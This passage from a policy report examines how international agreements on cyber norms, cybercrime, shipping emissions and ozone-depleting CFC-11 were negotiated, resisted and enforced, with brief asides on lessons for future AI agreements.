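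Other major powers have also been reluctant to accept limits. Pavlova and colleagues report that China supported the idea of a treaty but had a paragraph on states' responsibility for proxies removed from the group's final report. The United States opposed a treaty and had reservations about a checklist for applying the norms.

The final report, adopted by consensus in July 2025, replaced the temporary groups with a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. It works in five-year cycles and makes all its decisions by consensus, according to Global Partners Digital (2026). The first session, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead two specialist groups, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Iran and Russia had asked for changes to the agenda, saying it should match the agreed mandate more precisely.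 The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, then appointed the group leaders on her own authority. Nicaragua and Venezuela still wanted all members to approve such appointments, but the July session adopted its agenda without objection.

López got around the deadlock because the founding agreement had given her the power to make the appointments. She had no comparable power over the substance of the talks. Russia again called for legally binding agreements at the July session, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian information security association. Some states also blocked outside organizations from attending, citing rules that allow such objections. In November the chair was still circulating questions for the specialist groups, and the forum had produced no new commitments.

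### The cybercrime convention

Russia has had more success with a treaty on cybercrime. The Budapest Convention, a 2001 agreement drawn up by the Council of Europe, helps police in more than 80 countries share electronic evidence. Russia helped draft it but never signed, objecting that one article infringed its sovereignty. In 2017 Russia presented its own draft at the UN, and in 2019 the General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to negotiate a new treaty.

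*Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism'*, an explainer from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes how Moscow sought to criminalize political offenses such as extremism and subversion but got a treaty that mainly covers hacking and fraud. Western governments had opposed the talks, and by taking part they gave the treaty legitimacy but also kept most of Russia's proposals out. The talks didn't weaken the Budapest Convention, since more countries joined it after they began.

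The General Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime in December 2024. Human rights groups fear that repressive governments will use it to pursue dissidents, because parties must be able to intercept internet traffic and share evidence with one another. A party can refuse a request it considers political persecution, but this does little to protect dissidents when both governments are repressive. Other critics question Russia's motives. An article in Just Security called Russia the biggest source of cybercrime and doubted that the treaty would change that.

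Supporters answer that criminals operate across borders and many countries have no good way to get evidence from abroad. When the convention was adopted, British diplomats emphasized its safeguards, according to Digital Watch. Agusman and Rosandry (2026), in *Indonesia can't afford to sit out the first cybercrime treaty*, urged their country to ratify it before criminal syndicates outpaced the law. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*, Indonesia had signed on September 24, 2026, around the same time as India, Norway and the Netherlands.

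*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reported that 96 countries had signed the convention by early December, but only three had ratified it. It needs 40 ratifications to take effect. The United States hasn't signed, which matters because American companies hold much of the evidence that foreign police want. Russia planned to submit the treaty to its parliament by the end of 2026, with reservations it had not yet published. Those reservations could exclude a clause on judicial settlement of disputes. Without that exclusion, the clause might let other parties take Russia to the International Court of Justice, according to Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention*. Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony, has already opted out of part of the dispute settlement article.

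States still disagree about what the UN Cybercrime Convention should cover. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) reports that in January 2026 negotiators failed to agree on rules for the body that will oversee the convention, mainly because they disagreed about the role of outside groups. Governments will meet in January 2027 to consider a protocol that could add more crimes. Russia and Egypt have submitted proposals, and Pavlova and colleagues expect Russia or others to also raise AI.

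### The Obama-Xi pledge

The clearest test of a cyber promise between two rivals came outside the UN. On September 25, 2015, President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a competitive advantage. The pledge did not cover spying for national security. Stealing an AI company's model weights to help a foreign competitor would seem to break it, but stealing them for a military program might not. Checking compliance therefore requires knowing why the thief wanted the files, and inspectors face the same difficulty with biological research.

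In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a count of intrusions by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. The monthly number of compromised networks fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge cannot explain all of it. FireEye also saw a decline across 25 other countries, though China made similar promises to the United Kingdom and the G20 only in late 2015.

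The threat of penalties fits the timing better. In May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking companies. In the weeks before Xi's visit, American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that profited from stolen secrets, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington to negotiate. Xi also had domestic reasons to restrain the hackers. He was fighting corruption in the armed forces, where some hackers were thought to be selling their services privately, and at the end of 2015 he put military cyber units under a new command.

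Better concealment could also explain part of the fall, because FireEye could count only the intrusions it detected. For example, if the groups cut their intrusions by half and the share FireEye could detect fell to a third of its earlier level, the count would drop from 60 to 10 even though half of the hacking continued. FireEye did think that the remaining operations had become more focused and calculated. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at American technology and drug companies starting the day after the pledge.

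The improvement, whatever its cause, didn't last. In December 2018 the United States charged two men with working with China's civilian intelligence service to steal data from companies around the world, and officially accused China of violating the pledge. The United Kingdom, Australia and other allies supported the accusation, which China called a fabrication. The Trump administration was fighting a trade war with China and had an interest in finding a violation, but the allies had less reason to invent one. The charges also fit the view that some of the hacking had moved from the military to more careful civilian agencies and contractors.

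The pledge probably contributed to a real but temporary reduction in theft, mostly because Chinese companies stood to lose business if Xi refused. The two governments had not agreed on how to determine whether a theft had occurred or what its purpose was, so when relations worsened, neither had to accept the other's account.

### What public attribution achieves

Publicly accusing a state has practical uses. Technical details published with the accusation help companies find intruders in their networks, and an official finding can provide a basis for sanctions. When several governments make the accusation together, it is harder to dismiss as one country's propaganda. But most of the evidence stays secret, and charges against foreign intelligence officers rarely reach a courtroom where the defense could challenge them.

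Little evidence suggests that public accusations alone change states' behavior. The United States charged GRU officers in 2018 and again in 2020. In February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union blamed Russia. These accusations did Russia little harm. The Chinese case of 2015 was different because the United States threatened sanctions that China wanted to avoid.

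In the UN talks, China, Cuba and Pakistan supported an impartial international body to investigate cyberattacks, according to Kastelic, while the United States and several European governments treat attribution as a national decision. Both sides took nearly the opposite position on chemical weapons in Syria, where Western governments wanted international inspectors to name the attackers and China objected. An independent body could make findings harder to reject, but it would depend on intelligence that governments don't like to share and on access to computers in the suspected state's territory. Russia has argued that accusations need "undisputable technical facts," a standard that few investigations could meet. The OPCW's standard of reasonable grounds would be more practical if the investigators published their evidence.

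Defenders of the norms argue more modestly that shared expectations are useful even when states violate them. The 2015 experts wrote that norms let other countries assess a state's "activities and intentions." No state is on record as opposing the eleven norms, and governments accused of attacking civilian infrastructure usually deny it rather than claim a right to do it. Victims can therefore appeal to a common standard, though denial is easy. This argument is weaker when a leader proudly hints at such an attack, as Trump did about Caracas.

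UN researchers are now considering what diplomats who work on military AI could learn from the cyber talks (Lopez Conte, 2026, *From Cyberspace to AI*). Voluntary norms on military AI would be easier to negotiate than a treaty, but evidence of violations could be even harder to obtain than in cyberspace. A government accused of letting an AI system choose targets on its own could reply that an officer had approved each one, and that government would hold the records that might prove otherwise.

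## The blocked carbon price on shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, came close in 2025 to adopting the first global charge on an industry's greenhouse gas emissions. The United States threatened to punish countries that supported the charge, and governments postponed the decision for a year. In December 2026 they postponed it again and made a weaker outline the basis for further talks. The IMO's members can decide by majority, so no single state had a veto and the opponents had to change other governments' votes. They made many of their threats in public.

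### How the charge would work

Ships produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement don't cover international shipping. In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. Their plan for reaching it was the Net-Zero Framework. According to the IMO (2025), the framework would become part of MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships. It would apply to vessels over 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85 percent of international shipping's carbon dioxide.

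The framework combines a fuel standard, a charge on excess emissions and a fund. The standard limits the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy, including those from producing the fuel, and sets two targets for each ship. According to *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* (Gabbatiss, 2025), the easier target requires a cut of 4 percent in 2028 and 30 percent in 2035. The harder one starts at 17 percent and rises to 43 percent. A shipowner pays $380 for each tonne of emissions above the easier target and $100 for each tonne between the two. Owners who beat the harder target earn credits, which they can sell to owners who miss the easier one. The payments go into a fund that rewards clean ships and helps developing countries. Researchers at University College London expected it to raise $11 billion to $12 billion a year at first.

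A ship that made no cut would owe $380 a tonne on 4 of every 100 tonnes it emitted in 2028, and $100 a tonne on another 13. That comes to $2,820, an average of about $28 per tonne emitted. At the same prices, the average would reach $127 by 2035. Pacific island states had asked for a levy of at least $150 on every tonne, the European Union had proposed $100, and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents most of the world's shipowners, had proposed $20.

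More than 60 countries had favored a levy of that kind. China had proposed tradable credits instead, with support from Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa, and the framework grew out of a compromise proposed by Singapore. On April 11, 2025, Saudi Arabia forced a vote on the text and lost by 63 to 16. EU countries, China, India and Brazil voted in favor, while Russia and the United Arab Emirates voted against. Either 24 or 25 countries abstained, depending on the source, including Pacific island states that considered the text too weak. The American delegation had walked out earlier in the week. The shipowners' association BIMCO, in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), argued that support was "less than impressive" even then, because so many states with strong views had abstained.

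### American and Saudi objections

On August 12, 2025, four American cabinet secretaries set out their government's case against the framework in *Joint Statement on Protecting American Consumers and Shipping Industries* (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). They called it "effectively a global carbon tax on Americans levied by an unaccountable UN organization" and argued that it would raise the cost of energy, transport and cruises. They also wrote that it would help China by requiring expensive fuels that nobody could supply on a global scale, and that it would shut out liquefied natural gas (LNG) and biofuels, where American companies lead.

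The complaint about cost was well founded. In September 2025, sustainable methanol cost almost four times as much as ordinary ship fuel for the same amount of energy, according to prices in S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year* (2025). UCL researchers estimated that the cost of transporting traded goods could rise by around 5 percent in 2028 and by at least 20 percent by 2035.

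The complaint about fuels was weaker. The framework limits emissions without banning particular fuels, and some environmentalists objected that it allowed too much use of LNG and low-quality biofuels. The Renewable Fuels Association, one of the largest American biofuel groups, supported the framework because it expected to sell more fuel. The secretaries also claimed that even small vessels would owe millions of dollars, but the framework exempts ships of 5,000 gross tonnage or less. At $28 per tonne, a larger ship would have to emit about 35,000 tonnes in 2028 to owe $1 million.

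Other governments shared some of the doubts about the IMO's authority. BIMCO reports that several members thought a charge and a fund went beyond the scope of MARPOL, but the IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could decide to include them. Russia had raised a similar objection when the OPCW gained the power to assign blame for chemical attacks.

Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela, Sierra Leone and three other countries submitted an analysis that stressed inflation, according to the law firm King & Spalding. In October a Saudi delegate said the IMO could not adopt the framework as "a divided house." Saudi Arabia had helped to create that division. Saudi Arabia and the United States also had an interest in oil demand, which they mentioned less often. They are two of the largest oil producers, and ships burn about 350 million tonnes of fuel oil a year.

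### Threats against supporters

The August statement warned other IMO members that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate." On October 10, days before the meeting due to adopt the framework, three of the secretaries listed possible measures, including higher port fees, sanctions, investigations of anticompetitive practices, and a ban on some ships entering American ports. The threats also covered visas for ships' crews and sanctions on officials, according to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*. Bloomberg's *Trump Is Strong-Arming the World to Keep It Using Fossil Fuels* (2025) adds tariffs to the list. On October 16, President Trump wrote that the United States would not adhere to the charge "in any way, shape, or form."

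Nine diplomats also described private pressure, according to the San Juan Daily Star. They said that the Americans had used their harshest language on smaller countries, and that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had personally threatened several Caribbean and Latin American governments with retaliation. The State Department called the accusations of bullying false. E&E News' *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules* cites eight people from the European side who confirmed that delegates had reported threats of personal consequences. These sources were anonymous, but Anita Mäkinen, one of Finland's representatives, told Dialogue Earth that American lobbying targeted small island states and countries with large ship registries.

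The United States could not have avoided the charge by refusing to take part. Ships that break MARPOL's rules can lose the certificates they need for insurance and bank loans, even if they sail to countries outside the treaty. American ships on international routes would probably have had to comply, and American importers would have paid higher freight rates on foreign ships. An agreement that affects countries outside it discourages free riding, but it also gives a strong opponent a reason to defeat it. The ozone treaty's trade measures also affected non-members, which encouraged them to join.

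### The vote to adjourn

The meeting opened in London on October 14, 2025. The American and Saudi delegations challenged the agenda, and opponents then tried to change how the framework would take effect. Amendments to MARPOL normally become binding by tacit acceptance, on a fixed date at least 16 months after adoption, unless enough states object. Opponents proposed explicit acceptance, which requires governments to consent formally, so a government that did nothing would have counted against the framework instead of for it. BIMCO, whose members wanted a predictable start date, warned that the rules might then come into force much later than planned, or never.

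The delegates never voted on the procedure, because on October 17 Saudi Arabia called for a vote on adjourning the meeting for a year. The motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India, Panama and Kenya had supported the framework in April but now voted for the delay. Greece, Cyprus and Japan went from supporting the framework to abstaining. Some Pacific island states moved the other way because they had decided that a weak framework was better than none.

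The rules favored delay. Adjournment needed a simple majority, or 54 of the 106 votes cast, while adopting the framework would have taken two-thirds, or 71 votes on the same turnout. Even after a successful vote, states with more than half of the world's registered tonnage could have overturned the decision by objecting in writing, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year*. Renewable Matter's *United States halted the adoption of the Net Zero Framework* cites a report by the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List that states with well over half of the tonnage had changed their position since April. A few countries, such as Liberia and Panama, register a large share of the world's ships, so winning over a handful of governments could put the framework at risk even if most states supported it.

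According to Lloyd's List, Brazil argued that postponement amounted to "saying no to the measures" because governments would have to renegotiate every date in the text. Some delegates told Argus that the vote was equivalent to rejection, while others blamed "outside pressures" more than any problem with the framework (*IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). The adjournment also delayed three routine amendments bundled with the framework, including limits on air pollution in the northeast Atlantic.

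### The second postponement

Supporters of the framework regained ground at the IMO's next regular session, in spring 2026. *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, an account of UCL's analysis, reports that 59 states accepted the original text as the basis for further work. The State Department also declared victory at that session. In an announcement carried by Scoop as *U.S. Coalition Fractures Support For The IMO Global Carbon Tax*, it said that a coalition with Saudi Arabia, Liberia, Panama and Argentina had forced the IMO to consider alternatives without a carbon charge. Both accounts can be accurate, since a majority still preferred the framework but had agreed to discuss other proposals.

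Among countries that took a clear position at technical talks that September, observers counted 38 that spoke for keeping the charge at the center of the framework and 17, mostly oil producers, that spoke against it. *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks* (Schuler, 2026) also describes a wide range of proposals. Liberia wanted to tie the targets to the availability and price of cleaner fuels and largely replace the fund with tradable credits. Brazil wanted easier targets at the start, and Tuvalu wanted stricter ones.

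The members met again from November 30 to December 4, 2026, and were due to reconvene the adjourned session on the last day, but they never did. The United States had meanwhile resumed its threats. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from supporting states.

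The members approved a three-page outline of a new package instead of voting. According to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026), the two targets would start as one and split later, at a date and levels that governments still have to negotiate. Companies that missed the target could invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into the fund, an idea that came from a group that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq. Because the outline allows "investments with returns," a company could profit from missing its target. A delegate told Carbon Brief that small island states would be the last to benefit.

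The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to hold a vote. He said that members were looking for a compromise, and that forcing a decision that divided them could make it harder to write guidelines, pass national rules and certify fuels later (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He had also been reluctant to push through a majority vote in April 2025.

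His argument has some force. The charge would depend on governments to certify ships and check their fuel records, and a country that had lost the vote might do this badly. A charge adopted by a narrow vote could also have collapsed if the large ship registries had objected. But if the majority won't act until the opponents agree, the opponents have a veto, just as they would under a consensus rule. The United States and Saudi Arabia had little reason to settle quickly, since no charge applies while the talks continue.

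Dominguez said the talks in April 2027 would focus on the new text and not reopen the framework that members approved in 2025. The rules could be adopted in late 2027 at the earliest, which would allow them to take effect in 2029 and require ships to comply from 2030. Tonga warned that the outline was "simply delaying the major fights." Simon Kofe, a Tuvaluan minister, said his country might turn to the International Court of Justice, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

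Supporters could also go ahead alone, a version of Stedman's "departing train" strategy. The European Union already has its own fuel standard for shipping. Shipowners dislike regional rules because they could pay twice for the same emissions, so more of them might push reluctant governments toward a global agreement. But regional rules would miss many voyages and would raise no money for the global fund.

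### Pressure or honest disagreement

Many governments had doubts unrelated to American threats. Benoit Bardouille, Dominica's ambassador, feared that higher shipping costs would cause inflation in Caribbean states that import most of what they use. Papua New Guinea's delegate, Pawa Limu, wanted to know how the IMO would share out the money. Both concerns depended on rules that negotiators had not yet written. They also had reason to worry about the size of the fund. UCL's researchers estimated that rewards for clean ships alone could cost $12 billion to $24 billion a year in the early 2030s, which could have used up the expected revenue before any reached poorer countries.

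A larger fund would have answered much of the concern for poor importers. An IMO-commissioned study by UN Trade and Development found that a levy of $150 to $300 per tonne, with the revenue going to the least developed countries and small islands, would reduce global economic output less than the other options. Oil exporters opposed that levy. Brazil and Saudi Arabia disputed the study, so it didn't settle the question, but its finding shows that concern for poor importers did not justify rejecting every charge.

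Timing is the best evidence that pressure changed the outcome. The framework's main terms were the same in October as in April, but the American campaign had intensified. Fields quotes Tristan Smith of UCL, who studies shipping emissions and considers the worries about cost legitimate, as saying the American threats "were effective at changing positions" (*IMO's Net-Zero Framework adoption delayed by a year*). The week after the vote, many countries that had opposed adoption resumed negotiating how to implement the framework. This is easier to explain if they wanted to avoid an immediate vote than if they wanted the framework to fail. By December 2026, Carbon Brief listed China among the framework's supporters.

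The vote was also close enough that the United States could decide it by intimidating only a few of the IMO's members. If four of the 57 governments that voted to adjourn had voted against the motion, the result would have been a 53–53 tie and the motion would have failed.

Pressure explains less about the governments best able to resist it. China and India were harder to threaten than Dominica, although both had trade disputes with Washington at the time. China wanted more credit for wind propulsion and other technologies, and Greece has a large shipping industry. *Trump's anti-climate crusade crashes EU's COP30 preparations* (Weise, 2025) reported that after the vote, Greece also stopped the European Union from endorsing the charge again in its position for that year's climate summit. UCL's researchers called American and Saudi pressure "central" but said the full explanation was "difficult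 to decompose," according to India Shipping News' *Post-mortem on IMO's Net Zero Framework discussions*.

American threats probably account for the October adjournment, given how few votes had to change. But the unfinished rules on the fund better explain why the framework was so vulnerable six months after winning 80 percent of the votes cast. Governments that were unsure what they would receive had less reason to risk American retaliation. They might have been harder to frighten if negotiators had settled their shares of the fund before the vote.

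The United States was a spoiler because it openly wanted the framework to fail and threatened third countries to make that happen. It offered an alternative, a voluntary reward scheme that would include LNG, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). But a scheme without a mandatory charge would abandon the framework's main purpose, so changing the level of the charge or the use of the money would not have satisfied Washington.

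Saudi Arabia is harder to classify. It voted against the framework even though the text adopted the kind of credit trading that Saudi Arabia had supported, whereas Brazil accepted the compromise and kept defending it. But a Saudi-led group had asked for 2028 targets of 1.9 and 3.2 percent, far below the 4 and 17 percent in the final text. The December outline includes the investment option that Saudi Arabia wanted. Saudi Arabia will look more like a hard bargainer if it now accepts a binding charge, and more like a spoiler if it finds new objections in 2027.

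### Exits from climate treaties

Saudi Arabia had obstructed the UN climate talks for decades. Joanna Depledge, a scholar of those negotiations, argued in *Striving for No* (2008) that the country had joined the talks to prevent agreement rather than to get better terms. Its delegates raised procedural objections and linked help for countries vulnerable to climate change with compensation for oil exporters. They could do this because the talks run by consensus. Governments have never agreed on voting rules, largely because Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters opposed majority decisions. At the IMO, Saudi Arabia could be outvoted, as it was in April 2025, so it needed allies.

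The United States has more often damaged climate agreements by leaving them or declining to join. It signed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set emissions limits for rich countries, but President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 before the Senate had ratified it. The other parties went ahead, and the protocol took effect in 2005. The American refusal gave other governments an argument for doing less, but only Canada withdrew. It gave notice in 2011, complaining that Kyoto didn't cover the United States or China. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused new limits for the period after 2012.

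The Paris Agreement has been better at keeping its members. After Trump announced the first American withdrawal in 2017, Nicaragua and Syria joined. The United States returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026, and by then no other party had withdrawn. Each party chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it, so members gain little by leaving. This leniency also limits what the agreement can achieve. Far more governments changed their position on the shipping carbon price within six months, when the United States threatened to penalize those that supported it.

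Also in January 2026, Trump ordered the United States to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that underlies both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. No country had ever left it. The withdrawal takes effect a year after formal notice, so it is too early to know whether others will follow. The convention's November 2026 summit in Turkey ended without an agreement, but that is weak evidence that the American decision mattered, since the convention's consensus rule had produced deadlocks long before.

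## The ozone treaty and the illegal CFC-11 emissions

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and every UN member has since joined. The best-known of these chemicals are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Rich countries had to stop making CFCs by the mid-1990s and developing countries by 2010. But after 2012, factories in China secretly made and used large amounts of CFC-11. Scientists detected the emissions in the air, and Chinese authorities raided factories. No country left the treaty over the emissions, and by 2019 they had fallen back to their earlier level worldwide.

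### Why countries joined

The ozone layer protects every country, including those that do nothing to preserve it, so each had a reason to let others bear the cost. The treaty's negotiators used trade to change that. The original trade rules, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the protocol taking effect, with bans on products containing the chemicals to follow. A non-party could escape the import bans if the parties found that it was meeting the limits and it reported its data, according to the text in East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989). The penalty therefore targeted countries that avoided the limits, whether or not they objected to signing.

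The economist Scott Barrett thinks this ban is a main reason the treaty succeeded. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that each new member shrank the market open to outsiders, until staying out cost more than joining.

In an example with invented numbers, there are 100 identical countries, the phase-out costs each member 3, and the trade ban costs each country 0.1 for every country on the other side of it. The example leaves out the benefit to the ozone layer because one country's decision barely affects it. When 30 others have joined, a country loses 9.9 by joining (3 for the phase-out and 6.9 in trade with the 69 outsiders) but only 3 by staying out. When 90 others have joined, it loses 3.9 by joining and 9 by staying out. Joining is better once 65 others have joined. Without the ban, joining always costs 3 and staying out costs nothing,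 so every country would rather be a free rider.

With the same numbers, it is also possible that no country joins because no other country has. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, found that linking trade to a shared benefit is "at best" a coordination game, meaning that each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. The Montreal Protocol reduced this risk because it could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members already made up most of the market.

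The charge on shipping emissions would also have affected outsiders, and the United States fought it partly for that reason. But the big American chemical companies stood to profit from the end of CFCs, because the treaty's tightening limits assured them of a market for substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would phase the chemicals out.

Poorer countries needed different terms from richer ones. The 1987 text let developing countries with low consumption delay their cuts by ten years, but China and India stayed out until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for their conversion through a new Multilateral Fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, as countries with honest objections would once the terms had changed. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that China became the fund's largest recipient. The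 fund pays in installments and attaches conditions to each, which gives the other parties some influence over a government that falls behind.

### A slowdown in the atmosphere

CFC-11 went mostly into insulating foam, which leaks it for decades. The gas still supplies a quarter of the chlorine that reaches the ozone layer. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, so scientists expected the gas's concentration to fall faster as the supply left in old foam ran out. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline had instead slowed. At remote measuring sites, the concentration fell by a steady 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 a year from mid-2015 to mid-2017.

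A rough calculation converts this slowdown into emissions. Chemical reactions in the upper atmosphere destroy about 1.74% of the world's CFC-11 each year. In 2016, when the concentration was about 230 parts per trillion (ppt), they should have lowered it by 4.0 ppt. It fell by 1.0 ppt, so emissions must have added 3.0 ppt. From 2002 to 2012, the concentration averaged about 250 ppt. The reactions should have lowered it by 4.3 ppt a year, but it fell by 2.1 ppt, so emissions must have added 2.2 ppt. One ppt is roughly 23,000 tonnes, so emissions rose from about 51,000 to 69,000 tonnes a year. Using a fuller model and slightly different years, Montzka and colleagues estimated a rise from 54,000 to 67,000 tonnes a year, an increase of 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes.

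The calculation assumes that the atmosphere destroyed CFC-11 at a constant rate. If air circulated differently, the decline could slow without any new emissions. The team tested this with simulations based on actual weather and found that circulation might explain up to half of the apparent increase.

Two other measurements suggested a new source of emissions. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres grew by 50 percent, and in the simulations it grew only when emissions did. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air containing industrial pollutants from eastern Asia also began to contain extra CFC-11 after 2012. Old foam was an unlikely source because its leakage rate would have had to double in 15 years. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

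### Tracing the gas to eastern China

The remote sites could measure the global total but were too far away to map the source. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) used measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, two stations close enough to detect pollution plumes from the Chinese mainland. In Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers explain how they used weather data to simulate the path of each plume, which let them work out which pattern of emissions on the ground best matched the spikes at the two stations.

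In all four models, CFC-11 emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, give or take 3,000. Most of the increase came from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, but the method could not locate the sources more precisely. Eastern China accounted for only 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. The source of the remainder is still unknown because few stations could detect emissions from Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

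Air measurements also record only emissions, which are lower than production. Hu Jianxin, a Peking University professor who advised the treaty's bodies, used this gap to question the result. According to *In Depth* (2019), from the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, he reasoned that if a tonne of emissions implied ten tonnes of use, 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean 70,000 tonnes of illegal CFC-11 a year, more than China's entire quota for the main legal alternative. But the ten-to-one ratio is probably too high. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) cites industry estimates suggesting that production was up to two to four times the extra emissions. For eastern China, that would be 14,000 to 28,000 tonnes a year, which is still a lot to hide but far less than the legal market.

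### The factories

To find out who was using CFC-11, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese foam manufacturers and suppliers through online trading sites. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using it. The agency's *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China* says company executives described this as common practice. Salespeople may exaggerate, so the admissions alone would have been weak evidence, but laboratory tests later found CFC-11 in foam from three of the companies.

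China's environmental policies helped create the demand for CFC-11. Stricter building standards required more insulation, while the government was cutting supplies of the main legal foaming agent, HCFC-141b, as the protocol required. Its price rose, and some small firms went back to CFC-11. "Of course, we chose the cheaper foam agent," Zhang Wenbo, who owned a refrigerator factory in Shandong, told the New York Times in an investigation that Pulse Kenya republished as *In a high-stakes environmental whodunit, many clues point to china*.

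Local officials knew about some of the illegal production. A court verdict described a plant that made 1,100 tons of CFC-11 in the 11 months before it closed in 2012, and a provincial environmental office wrote in 2016 of "quite vigorous" illegal production. Other officials may have protected the trade. Scientific American's *Mystery Solved* reports that some businesses boasted that local governments called them before inspections. The protocol relies on national governments to report production, and the official figures stayed close to zero throughout.

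### China's response

China's first reaction was partly hostile. At a meeting of the parties in July 2018, its delegation accepted the atmospheric study but condemned EIA's report as "baseless accusations" and said EIA had used illegal methods. By November, Yang records, China was acknowledging that its monitoring of ozone-depleting chemicals was "extremely weak." But when Rigby and colleagues published the following May, officials insisted that significant use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible," according to *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou 2019). A government meteorologist told Caixin that there were too few stations to trust the estimate. He was right about the shortage, but even the low end of the estimate, 4,000 tonnes a year, was a serious breach.

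The Chinese government acted anyway, inspecting 1,172 companies in late 2018 and fining six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan, according to UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Police and environmental officials broke up three secret production sites. The government stationed supervisors at all 16 plants whose by-products included carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Chemical companies offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production.

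Global emissions then fell by 18,000 tonnes in a single year, to about 52,000 tonnes in 2019. Montzka and colleagues attributed about 60 percent of the decline since 2014–2017 to eastern China, with a margin of 30 percentage points either way. They estimated that unreported production worldwide had averaged 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year. Air measurements showed that most of this production had stopped, which the inspections alone could not have established because the raids uncovered only about 43 tonnes of finished CFC-11.

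It is less certain how much of the improvement came from international exposure. In eastern China, emissions of carbon tetrachloride and a related gas, CFC-12, dropped one to two years before CFC-11 emissions did. This suggests that production was already declining during 2017 and 2018, perhaps before the first study came out in May 2018. China had tightened controls on carbon tetrachloride that January. Exposure probably sped up an existing crackdown and turned it into a national campaign.

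### Why the treaty held

The Chinese government could dispute the measurements but not suppress them, because CFC-11 drifted to stations in other countries and two independent global networks recorded the same trend. At Sverdlovsk, by contrast, the KGB had confiscated the hospital records. An AI agreement may not have outside evidence as good as the CFC-11 measurements.

The stakes were also low. Illegal CFC-11 saved foam makers some money but gave China no military or strategic advantage, so other countries had no reason to resume production in response. China's government would have gained little from the treaty's collapse and had much to lose, because it wanted a reputation for compliance and its companies sold legal substitutes and received money from the fund. In the deterrence model's terms, its S was negative, so exposure hurt it even without a formal penalty.

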